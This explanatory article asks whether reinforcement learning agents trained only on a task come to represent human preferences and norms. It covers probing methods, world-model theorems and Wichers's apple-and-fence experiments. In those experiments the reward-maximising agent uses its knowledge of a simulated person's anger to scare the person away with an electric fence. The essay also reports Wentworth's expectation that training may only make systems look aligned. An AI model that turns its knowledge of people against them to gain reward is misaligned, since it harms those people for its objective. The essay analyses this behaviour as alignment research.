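# Do reinforcement learning agents trained only on a task learn human preferences, and does that keep them within norms?

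## Rewards, preferences, norms and probes: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to accumulate more reward. Often the reward measures success at a task, such as points in a game or distance driven, and includes nothing about the people nearby. Those people can still help or hinder the task, so the agent might learn to represent what they want even though nobody set out to teach it that. A further question is whether this knowledge would keep the agent within the rules people live by.

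Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, built a small simulated world in which an agent earns reward for collecting apples. If the agent takes too many, a simulated person in the same space becomes angry and starts taking them back, which reduces the agent's reward. The reward has no term for the person's feelings, but an agent that can anticipate the anger will end up with more reward than one that cannot.

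The agent may not need to learn much about the person. It has to distinguish states in which the person is about to object from other states, but it does not have to represent why the person objects, or even that there is a person. If the person always got angry at the same number of apples, a running count would be enough, and it is not obvious that such a count should be called knowledge of a preference.

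### How a reward trains an agent

At each step the agent is in a state, which here means the positions of things, the apples collected so far and the condition of the person. It chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim of training as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the sum, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the best policy would ignore an angry person whose reaction came one step later.

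The action value, or Q value, of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the largest Q available in the next state),

where s is the state, a the action and R the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9, that an apple brings a reward of 1, and that an angry person takes three apples back at the next step. Ignore everything after that. When the person is calm, taking an apple is worth 1. When the person is on the verge of anger, it is worth 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. Waiting is worth 0 in both cases. The better action changes with the person's mood, although mood appears nowhere in the reward.

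In Q-learning, the agent starts with poor estimates of these values and corrects them as it acts. After each action, it shifts its estimate towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best next action. A table can hold all the estimates when the world has few states, but it would be impossibly large when the agent sees its world as an image, so a neural network replaces it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the first deep learning model to learn control policies directly from raw pixels in this way.

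A typical network of this kind, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in code, takes in four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels. It passes them through three layers of image filters and a layer of 512 numbers, then returns one Q value per action. The agent takes the action with the largest Q value, apart from occasional random moves to explore. The numbers the network computes between its input and its output are its hidden activations. Nobody decides what any of the 512 should represent. Training changes the network's weights until the Q values are right, and the activations become whatever produces those values. But if the right Q values depend on whether the person is about to object, the 512 numbers must contain some information correlated with the person's mood.

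All of this describes task-only training, in which the reward measures success at the task and has no term for what people want. Training on human feedback puts people's judgements into the reward. In the version Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a separate network learns to score states by how well they satisfy human preferences, and its score becomes the agent's reward.

An agent trained only on a task gives no weight to anything its reward omits. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. In their simulation, a robot that optimised only the stated reward walked over the vase. Alice cares about her vase at least as much as the other person cares about the apples, but her displeasure, unlike theirs, never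 affects the robot's reward.

### Preferences and norms

A preference is what a person, real or simulated, wants to be the case, whether or not they can enforce it. Alice has a preference about the vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its various members in different situations. Norms are typically kept in place by social pressure and sanctions, which are penalties that others impose on rule-breakers. Some norms are also laws, such as which side of the road to drive on, while others are not, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

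The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes norms from preferences. A preference may be one person's momentary wish, while a norm sets a standard that outlasts the situation and applies to anyone in equivalent circumstances. Norms also vary with context. For example, punching someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not in the street.

Preferences and norms can differ completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. People can go on expecting a norm to hold when their own case is evidence against it. An agent that knew exactly what each of these landlords wanted would find no objection to the couple, but it would miss the norm, because the norm depends on what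 the landlords expect of one another.

This restricts what experiments in the apple world can show. Its one simulated person has a tolerance limit, and an agent that learns this limit has learned something about that person. The apple world has no group or shared rule, so even a clear result would not show whether agents learn norms.

A norm violation is an action that breaks a norm, whatever the agent knew or intended. An agent that has not learned a norm may still follow it, for instance because breaking it would never have earned any reward, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the agent has learned the norm.

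### Reading a network with a probe

Researchers train a second, much smaller model on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the simplest version. For the apple agent, researchers would let the trained agent act, saving its activations at each step and noting whether the person is content or angry. They would then train a small classifier, the probe, on part of these records to predict the person's condition from the activations alone, and test it on the rest. The agent's weights would stay fixed throughout.

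A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a score. The probe is deliberately simple because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, a complicated one may compute the property itself from other features, in which case its success reveals little about the network under study.

Probes are often graded by their AUC, the area under a curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three moments when the person is content (the positive cases), and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three moments when the person is angry (the negative cases). Pairing each content moment with each angry one gives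 nine pairs.

| | Angry, 0.6 | Angry, 0.3 | Angry, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Content, 0.7 | right | right | right |
| Content, 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

The probe ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only the order of the scores, not the accuracy of decisions based on them. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe would classify only four of the six moments correctly. With so few cases, a single pair changes the AUC by 0.11, which is a reason for caution with small test sets.

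A probe's score also needs a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. For an agent that sees images, a natural baseline is the same kind of classifier trained on the raw image. If that classifier predicts equally well, the agent's activations have added nothing that the probe could not have found in the image.

### Readable, used, and given weight

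"The agent has learned what the person wants" can mean that an observer can read the preference from the agent's activations, that the agent uses the preference to choose its actions, or that the agent gives the preference weight for its own sake. People easily conflate these claims, but each claim needs different evidence.

To show that the person's condition can be read from the agent's network, a probe has to predict it on fresh cases, and do so better than the baseline. Comparison with a second agent gives further evidence. Wichers trained one that lost no reward when the person took apples, so tracking the person's anger would not have helped it earn more. If a probe works well on the first agent and poorly on the second, its success on the first is probably due to the link between the person and the reward, rather than to something any network trained on such images would learn.

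Even if a probe can read information from an agent's activations, the agent may not use it. Belinkov reviews experiments in which researchers gave every training example the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task, and probes still learned to predict it from the resulting network. To show that an agent uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the agent does, and Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can delete the information by removing from the activations h whatever lies along the probe's direction w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether behaviour changes. They can also record the relevant part of the activations while the person is about to object, insert it while the person is calm, and check whether the agent now acts as if the person were about to object. A deletion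 that changes nothing is hard to interpret, since the network may also hold the information elsewhere.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, carried out a full test of this kind on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes used the agent's activations to predict where it would later move and which way it would push each box, and far outperformed probes on the raw board. They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. When they added the probe's directions to the activations of the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for edits of similar size from random probes, whose results varied widely. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. *Planning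 in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applies the same standard to the same game, measuring the fraction of edits that change the agent's action as predicted. These experiments show what good evidence that an agent uses information about someone's preferences would look like, but they don't provide that evidence, because they tested only information about the agent's own future moves.

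An agent can also use a preference against the person who holds it. In the apple world, the agent can switch on an electric fence that scares the person away, and the best policy is to do so just before the person's anger breaks out. Such an agent would pass a test of whether it uses the preference, even though its conduct isn't respectful.

An agent gives weight to a preference or a norm for its own sake if it still complies when nothing else rewards compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic motives in people. Someone who follows a norm instrumentally does so to gain a benefit, avoid a reprimand or meet expectations, and will stop once these are gone, while someone with an intrinsic motive feels a pull to comply regardless. In experiments, participants in anonymous games routinely cooperate even when they know they will play only once,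 which is some evidence that people have intrinsic motives.

The matching experiment for the apple agent would keep the person's anger but remove the person's power to recover the apples. If the agent still held back, and so gave up apples it could have had, the person's preference would have some influence apart from the threat of losing apples. The experimenter would have to continue training under the new conditions, or at least make the change visible to the agent, because a network with frozen weights that sees the same images will act as before, and its restraint would then be left over from the old penalty. The definition of the Q value is a reason to expect restraint to fade with further training, because no term in the sum favours holding back once the anger no longer leads to lost apples.

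An agent can break a norm once and still give it some weight, just as a diner may feel they should tip 20% and still leave the waiter nothing. The relevant measure is how much reward the agent gives up, over many trials, to comply when compliance no longer increases its reward.

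## Why an agent rewarded only for a task might model what people want

Wichers's apple agent gets more reward if it can anticipate one person's anger, and similar reasoning applies to any agent that works among people. Some of people's reactions to an agent change its reward, as when a pedestrian blocks a delivery robot or a customer cancels an order. An agent that predicts these reactions can avoid the ones that reduce its reward, so training will tend to favour whatever computations make the predictions possible. Because people's reactions depend partly on what they want, a network that represents what they want should predict those reactions better, and get more reward, than one that does not.

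The early steps of this argument are fairly safe. The best action for one agent depends on how the others will behave, and *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of social reasoning in language models, notes that agents in shared environments commonly learn a model of the others' policies for this reason. Whether such modelling helps an agent depends on the circumstances. In *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma with Incremental Rewards*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which only some strategies inferred other players' beliefs and intentions. Those strategies came to prevail, provided that the agents reasoned imperfectly and there was some uncertainty about higher gains later in the game. A bias towards optimistic beliefs evolved alongside them, so selection for payoff did not simply favour accuracy. The simulation also included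 these strategies ready-made, whereas a neural network would have to develop the inference during training.

### What the world-model theorems prove

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. People are part of an agent's environment, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions would also have learned to predict how people react.

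The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P. These transition probabilities never change, the agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. The agent receives a goal and the current state, then picks an action without randomising. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

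Competence enters through a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

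|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimate comes from offering the agent bets. In an invented example, a person objects with probability 0.3 when the agent takes an apple in a certain state. An observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to return to that state ten times and take an apple each time, but one succeeds if the person objects at most r times and the other if the person objects more than r times. The agent cannot influence the outcome of each attempt, so it does best by committing to the likelier option, and its first action shows which one it has chosen. A perfect agent will choose "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switch to "at most r" when r reaches 3, the median number of objections. From the switch, the observer can work out that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. More repetitions narrow this range.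 An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which widens it.

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and to 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Longer goals can also make up for poor performance. At δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2 for depth 101 but still shrinks towards zero as depth increases. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and depth 101 the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value. An agent could therefore satisfy the regret bound without having learned that a usually placid neighbour occasionally calls the police.

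Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that violated the competence assumption. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method therefore doesn't need agents to be competent at every goal, at least in a small environment.

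Two of the theorem's assumptions fit poorly with agents that live among people. Many trained agents randomise, and moods and intentions are usually hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below ½, because an agent that only had to do half as well as the best could toss a coin between the two options every time and reveal nothing. With goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is then at most

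√[ 2P(1 − P)L / n ] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ].

This still falls as 1/√n, although L grows without limit as δ approaches ½. Cifuentes also obtained a faster rate, (log n)/n, for agents that do not randomise, using simpler goals that offer a choice between only two sequences.

The theorem's extension to hidden states is weak support for the idea that a task-trained agent must learn what people privately want. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The agent needs its knowledge only for the first action, which is a bet on which option is likelier. After that, it can satisfy the test goals as well as anyone could by wandering at random, because it will eventually reach the right state as often as needed. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the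 result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might fail if delay were penalised, because wandering would no longer be optimal. Both exceptions matter for reinforcement learning, since a discount factor penalises delay and a reward for apples concerns something the agent can see, whereas the wishes of the apples' owner are hidden.

### Agents with one goal or a short horizon

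Both papers assume an agent that can be given many different goals and does well at them, but the apple agent has one fixed goal. Richens and colleagues state that fully determining the transition probabilities requires the optimal policy for multiple goals.

Watching an agent pursue one goal reveals little about what a person wants. In the earlier example, an apple is worth 1 and losing three at the next step is worth −2.7. If taking an apple makes the person angry only with probability p, then taking it is worth 1 − 2.7p and waiting is worth 0, so the agent should take it whenever p is below about 0.37. Someone who sees the agent take the apple learns only that p is probably below 0.37. The agent would behave the same way whether the person objected 1% or 36% of the time.

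If the network computes the value 1 − 2.7p, it holds more information than if it computes only the resulting action, but the value still depends only on the expected loss. A 20% chance of losing three apples and a 60% chance of losing one both give the apple a value of 0.46. The agent has learned the average loss from the person's reaction, which is less than learning how the person reacts.

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is a negative result for very short-sighted agents, whose goals have to come true immediately after their first action. Even a perfect policy for all such goals puts no informative limit on the transition probabilities. To reach a state in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that is.

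Most of the agents in experiments on implicit preferences have one fixed goal and a long horizon. Neither theorem settles whether such an agent contains a model of the people around it, so the case that the apple agent has one rests on the informal argument and on experiment. Even where the first theorem applies, it proves only that the policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say that it does not establish how the agent uses that model, for instance whether it plans with it.

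### Distinctions that do not affect reward

The calculation with the apples illustrates a general limit on what an agent needs to represent. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a world model has to represent only what is sufficient for useful prediction and control. A network that estimates action values can therefore treat two states as the same whenever Q(s₁, a) = Q(s₂, a) for every action a. A network that outputs only actions can discard even more, because it has to distinguish two states only if their best actions differ.

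This limit depends on consequences, which may not match what people want. The table shows three invented neighbours, with the same rewards and discount factor as before.

| What the neighbour wants | What the neighbour does when the agent takes an apple | Value of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| More apples left on the tree | Takes three apples back | −1.7 |
| More apples left on the tree | Looks unhappy and does nothing | 1 |
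| Quiet near the tree | Takes three apples back | −1.7 |

The agent has to distinguish the first neighbour from the second, who wants the same thing, but not from the third, who wants something different. It may well learn nothing about a person who cannot or will not affect its reward, or about a norm that nobody enforces.

A network may contain more information than its training requires. Belinkov reviewed experiments in which networks retained information that could not have helped them, so an agent may drop a preference that doesn't affect its reward, but it won't necessarily do so. Wichers tests this directly by comparing agents that lose reward when they anger the person with agents that don't.

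Modelling preferences should be more useful to an agent in a more varied environment. If the agent could sometimes pick apples silently, the first neighbour would still object and the third would not, so the agent would benefit from telling them apart. If the first neighbour also chased away birds and fenced the tree, the agent could predict all of this from the single fact that he wants the apples, instead of learning a separate reaction for every new situation. The apple world has only one person and one kind of grievance, so it gives the agent little reason to model preferences.

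### From behaviour to wants

An agent could learn to predict everything a person would do without learning what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which stands for how the person turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's policy is π = p(R). The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function. A person who takes apples back might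 want apples and plan well, or might want to be rid of apples and plan badly.

An observer who then tries to serve the person's wishes can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues and note that whatever the observer does will, under some reward function, fall short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The natural reply is that the second explanation of the apple owner is absurd, and that a sensible learner would prefer the simplest one. The main contribution of the paper is to show that simplicity does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Three strange explanations then turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

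- the person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs the observed behaviour;
- the person wants to perform exactly the actions they do perform, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few extra instructions. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible. The counterpart predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly longer.

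These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. It is a conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the strange ones, and the paper supports it with qualitative arguments. For example, a sensible account of human bias would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

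Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. People can agree about one another's motives because they already share such assumptions.

An agent trained only on a task has no incentive to learn which of two sets of preferences a person has if both imply the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, calls such sets "prediction-identical" and compares them to two theories that no data could ever tell apart. The apple agent's reward depends on what the person does, so that reward will never correct it for encoding the wrong set.

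This objection weakens the instrumental argument less than it may seem to, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows how the person would act in every state. A real agent has seen only a small sample of states and has to generalise. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that a reward function is usually a much more succinct and robust description of a task than a policy is. An agent might therefore learn to represent something like the person's wants because this is an efficient way to predict new behaviour, but that representation might not match what the person would recognise as their own wishes.

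In a simulation, the programmer decides what the simulated person wants, so researchers can compare a probe's output with a known answer. With real people, they would have to base their labels on what people say or do, and choosing those labels would introduce normative assumptions.

### Alignment by default

A more hopeful argument starts from the concepts that good predictors tend to form. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks whether AI systems might end up aligned, meaning that they pursue what people value, if developers carry on with current methods, and puts the chance at about 10%.

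Wentworth agrees that predictive power alone is not enough. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict all their behaviour, but nobody could point to which part of it was their values. Real networks cannot represent that much detail, so they have to summarise. Wentworth calls a summary a natural abstraction if it keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it and discards the rest. "Tree" is an example, because the exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to a distant observer. Networks of many designs, trained only to predict, end up with a single neuron or a simple pattern of activations that responds to trees. By analogy, Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of such networks will contain a similarly simple representation of human values.

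The next step is further training on data about what people want. Such data are always imperfect, and a capable system might learn to satisfy the process that collects them, including its errors. But a network that already represents human values could fit the data most easily by using that representation. The data must be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the network to learn the details of the collection process. Wentworth allows that no data may meet both conditions and gives this step a 10–20% chance. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, in line with the overall figure of 10%, which Wentworth roughly halves for the long term. The failure Wentworth most expects is that training shapes the system to look as if it does what people want. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, not measurements.

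The essay discusses training for some other task only in a side note, where Wentworth suggests that a system might use its model of human values to fill in requirements the task leaves unstated. The essay gives no separate estimate for this case. Its argument also relies on extensive earlier training for prediction, which gives the network its concepts. Language models have had such training, but the apple agent has not, so it has to learn any concept of the person from gaining and losing apples.

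One reviewer of the essay accepted that different learning systems might converge on concepts such as "tree", but thought that "human values" was ambiguous. The phrase could mean the values an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection, which nobody could recognise from examples, or whatever people ordinarily use it for, which is full of contradictions and would make a poor target. This reviewer considered 10% much too high. Another argued that ready-made concepts reduce the data needed to learn human values but don't eliminate the need for it, so the usual problems of relating data to values remain.

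Wentworth replied that nearly all readers had missed a distinction between the inputs to human values and the values themselves. Wentworth was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people rather than random sets of atoms, but was much less confident about the values, which vary more between cultures. This distinction greatly weakens the argument as a reason to expect agents to learn implicit preferences, because an agent can have a clear concept of a vase without any concept of someone caring about it. Norms are presumably a harder case, since they differ from group to group.

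Unlike task-only training, Wentworth's scenario includes data about what people want. This is an advantage because even noisy data of this kind indicate which outcomes are good, and so help rule out explanations in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want.

### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Designers can also build the inference in. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a robot that optimised only the stated reward walked over Alice's vase. They wrote an algorithm that infers the missing preference from the state of the house, which already reflects what Alice wants because she has been living there. She could easily have broken the vase while crossing the room, so finding it intact suggests that she wants it kept that way.

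The algorithm considers many possible reward functions for Alice, each given by a list of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. For each, it computes the probability that someone with those preferences, acting for T steps, would have left the house in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all histories that end in s₀, of p(history | θ).

It selects the weights that make s₀ most probable. The robot then plans with a combined reward, θ_Alice + λθ_task, where λ sets the importance of the stated task. With this reward, the robot walked around the vase.

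In another test, the stated reward was zero, so the robot had no task. The room contained three apple trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice began and held two apples when the robot arrived. The algorithm inferred that Alice valued apples in the basket, and the robot continued her harvesting.

The algorithm deals with underdetermination by assuming a planner. It assumes Alice is noisily rational, meaning she nearly always picks an action that is much better than the alternatives and picks almost at random when the options are about equally good. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because people's mistakes are systematic. Some ambiguity also remains. In a test where Alice had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running, the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because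 the evidence was hardly enough to tell the two preferences apart.

This method does not require Alice to react to the robot or even be present, and her preference does not have to affect the task reward, so the relevance limit does not apply. The robot's objective also includes her inferred preferences, whereas a task-trained agent may model someone's preferences without being restrained by them.

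These advantages depend on a lot of prior knowledge. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact workings of the environment and a hand-written list of features, and it also needs a reasonable guess at how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes she had 100 steps, and she collected only two apples, it infers that she cares little about apples. It can also miss preferences that Alice never had to act on. When the vase was far from any route she would have taken, finding it unbroken was not evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase once the algorithm treated Alice's starting point as unknown, because some of her possible routes then passed it. Other preferences don't show in anyone's behaviour. For example, people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

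## The apple-and-fence experiment and the attempt to repeat it

Wichers tested the instrumental argument in the apple world, a small grid where a simulated person gets angry and takes apples back once the agent has collected too many. The agent can scare the person off by switching on the electric fence, but it loses some reward for doing so.

The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), the kind of image-reading network described earlier. Wichers labelled moments from the simulation by whether the person's preference was fulfilled: 0 if the person was angry or had been scared off, and 1 otherwise. A classifier learned to predict these labels from 50 examples, and Wichers tested it on another 500. Training a classifier on so few examples would be useful because labelling data about real people would take someone's time.

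### The best policy drives the person away

Using the fence lowers the agent's reward, so the agent does best by waiting until just before the anger breaks out. If there were no penalty, the agent could switch the fence on at the start and would have no reason to predict the person's mood.

An invented example shows the value of timing the fence well. Suppose the fence reduces the agent's reward by 2 and keeps the person away for good. From step 5 onwards, the angry person takes one apple per step, each worth 1, until the fence goes on. The table gives the discounted loss of reward for each choice, with a discount factor of 0.9.

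| When the agent switches on the fence | Cost of the fence | Cost of lost apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Step 4 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Step 5, after losing one apple | 1.18 | 0.59 | 1.77 |
| Never | 0 | 5.90 | 5.90 |

The agent could also avoid the anger by not taking any more apples. But if it could otherwise pick one per step from step 5 onwards, stopping would lose it 5.90 in reward, far more than the 1.31 it loses by building a well-timed fence. In this example, leaving the person alone would be the better choice only if the penalty for building the fence were more than 9. An agent that knew the person's limit perfectly would use that knowledge to get rid of the person when doing so loses the least reward.

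Wichers labels this outcome 0 because the person has been scared off. So the agent that earns the most reward ends up in states where, by Wichers's definition, the person's preference is not fulfilled.

### What each comparison rules out

The classifier trained on the agent's activations reached an AUC of 0.93. Wichers compared this with several other classifiers that had the same task but different inputs.

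| What the classifier received | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 | 7 |
| The best single activation | 0.88 | 12 |
| The image | 0.80 | 20 |
| The agent's Q values | 0.79 | 21 |
| Activations of an agent with no penalty when the person takes apples | 0.79 | 21 |
| The output of an autoencoder | 0.60 | 40 |

The comparison with the image shows that the label was easier to learn from the agent's activations than from the picture. The activations can't contain any information about the person that the image lacks, because a standard DQN has no memory and computes them from the image. With enough labelled examples and a flexible enough classifier, a classifier trained on the image should do at least as well. The gap between 0.93 and 0.80 reflects what a classifier can learn from 50 examples. The agent had already partly converted the pixels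 into something related to the person's condition, and the classifier could use that.

An autoencoder was used to check whether any network that had learned to summarise these images could have done as well as the agent. It is trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Using that list gave an AUC of only 0.60, so compression alone does not explain the agent's advantage. But the autoencoder is a weak comparison, because it did much worse than the raw image. It is trained to reproduce pixels, so if a person's mood changes only a few of them, leaving out the mood adds little to its error. The agent's better result shows that it kept information that a summary trained only to reproduce pixels would lose, but many other kinds of training might keep that information too.

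The agent's Q values reached only 0.79, which fits the earlier point that quite different situations can have the same value. The label's definition may also have lowered this score, because it gives a 0 both to an angry person, who is bad for the agent's reward, and to an absent one, who is good for it. A simple classifier based on low Q values would find the angry moments but miss the ones after the fence.

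A single activation reached 0.88, so it carried much of the signal. It could represent the person's anger, but it could equally be a running count of apples. The 0.88 may also be slightly too high, because the best of several hundred activations will get an inflated score if the same examples are used both to choose it and to score it.

The most informative comparison is with the agent that had no penalty. Its activations gave an AUC of 0.79, about the same as the image. If the 0.93 had come from the architecture, from training on these images, or from learning to find apples, this agent should have matched it. The natural explanation for the gap is the link between the person and the reward, which no other comparison isolates.

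Two things could weaken this conclusion. First, an agent that loses nothing to an angry person has no reason to give up anything for the fence, so if it chooses its own actions during the test, it will meet a different mixture of calm, angry and absent people. Some mixtures are easier to classify than others, and that alone could change the AUC. Testing both networks on the same recorded moments would remove this problem. Second, two DQNs trained with identical rewards can end up with quite different activations by chance, so the comparison needs several agents of each kind before the whole gap of 0.14 can be attributed to the penalty.

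Even a perfect version of this control could not show whether the agent had a model of the person or only a running count. Varying the limit would help distinguish the two. If some people tolerated three apples and others ten, and something in the image indicated each person's limit, an agent with only a count would do badly.

The paper's abstract states that the classifier can serve as a reward function that makes an agent more beneficial to humans, but the conclusion leaves testing this to future work. The AUCs measure how well the classifier labels moments from an existing agent, and an agent trained with the classifier as its reward function would produce different moments.

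### The second attempt, in the grid and in Doom

Wichers returned to the question with a team at AI Safety Camp 2020, a programme in which small groups work on research projects. In *Extraction of human preferences*, Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021) asked whether the result would hold with other ways of extracting the agent's knowledge and in another environment. They wanted to build a preference predictor that needed few labelled examples.

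They tried three methods. In one, which they called agent fine-tuning, they took part of the trained agent's network, added new layers on top, and trained the result to predict whether the person's preference was satisfied. This method is the closest to the original classifier, but the description doesn't make entirely clear whether the agent's own layers could also change during this training. If those layers could change, a good score would show that the agent's network was a good starting point, but not that the preference was already readable in it.

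The second method first compressed the activations into fewer numbers to try to make better inputs. The third searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the agent's connections that could predict the preference by itself. It scored every weight for usefulness and kept the highest-scoring ones. This technique was developed on untrained networks with random weights, so even good predictions from the subnetwork would have needed comparing with those from an untrained network.

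The baseline was a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, trained on what the environment looked like. As before, the team used 50 examples for training and 500 for validation, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Method | AUC in the grid | AUC in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Image classifier (baseline) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Compressed activations | 0.82 | not reported |
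| Subnetwork of the agent | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the grid, fine-tuning beat the baseline by 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the original experiment. The other two methods did worse than using the image. The agent may still have had the information, since fine-tuning the same kind of agent gave 0.91. Compression can discard the relevant part of the activations. The best subnetwork in the grid was missing a quarter of the connections, and removing that many can damage what the rest compute.

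The second environment was built on the shooter game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire a weapon. A monster stood in for the human, and its "preference" was whether it was attacking the agent or an infected marine. Here fine-tuning and the image classifier tied at 0.82, even though the team had run 60 rounds of tuning to find good settings.

Calling this a preference is a stretch. The label records whom the monster is attacking, which is closer to an action than to a wish and may be visible on the screen. The tie is still informative about the method, because an agent under attack has a strong reason to notice it, so this should have been a favourable case for implicit learning. An AUC of 0.82 is far above guessing, so the agent's network very probably held the information, but the information was no easier to learn from 50 labels using the network than using the picture.

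Wichers, Volpato and colleagues concluded that with limited training data their techniques did no better than the baseline in Doom, and decided not to continue the research. They had also started building an environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II, but training an agent there was unstable and took a lot of resources, and they dropped it after seeing the Doom results.

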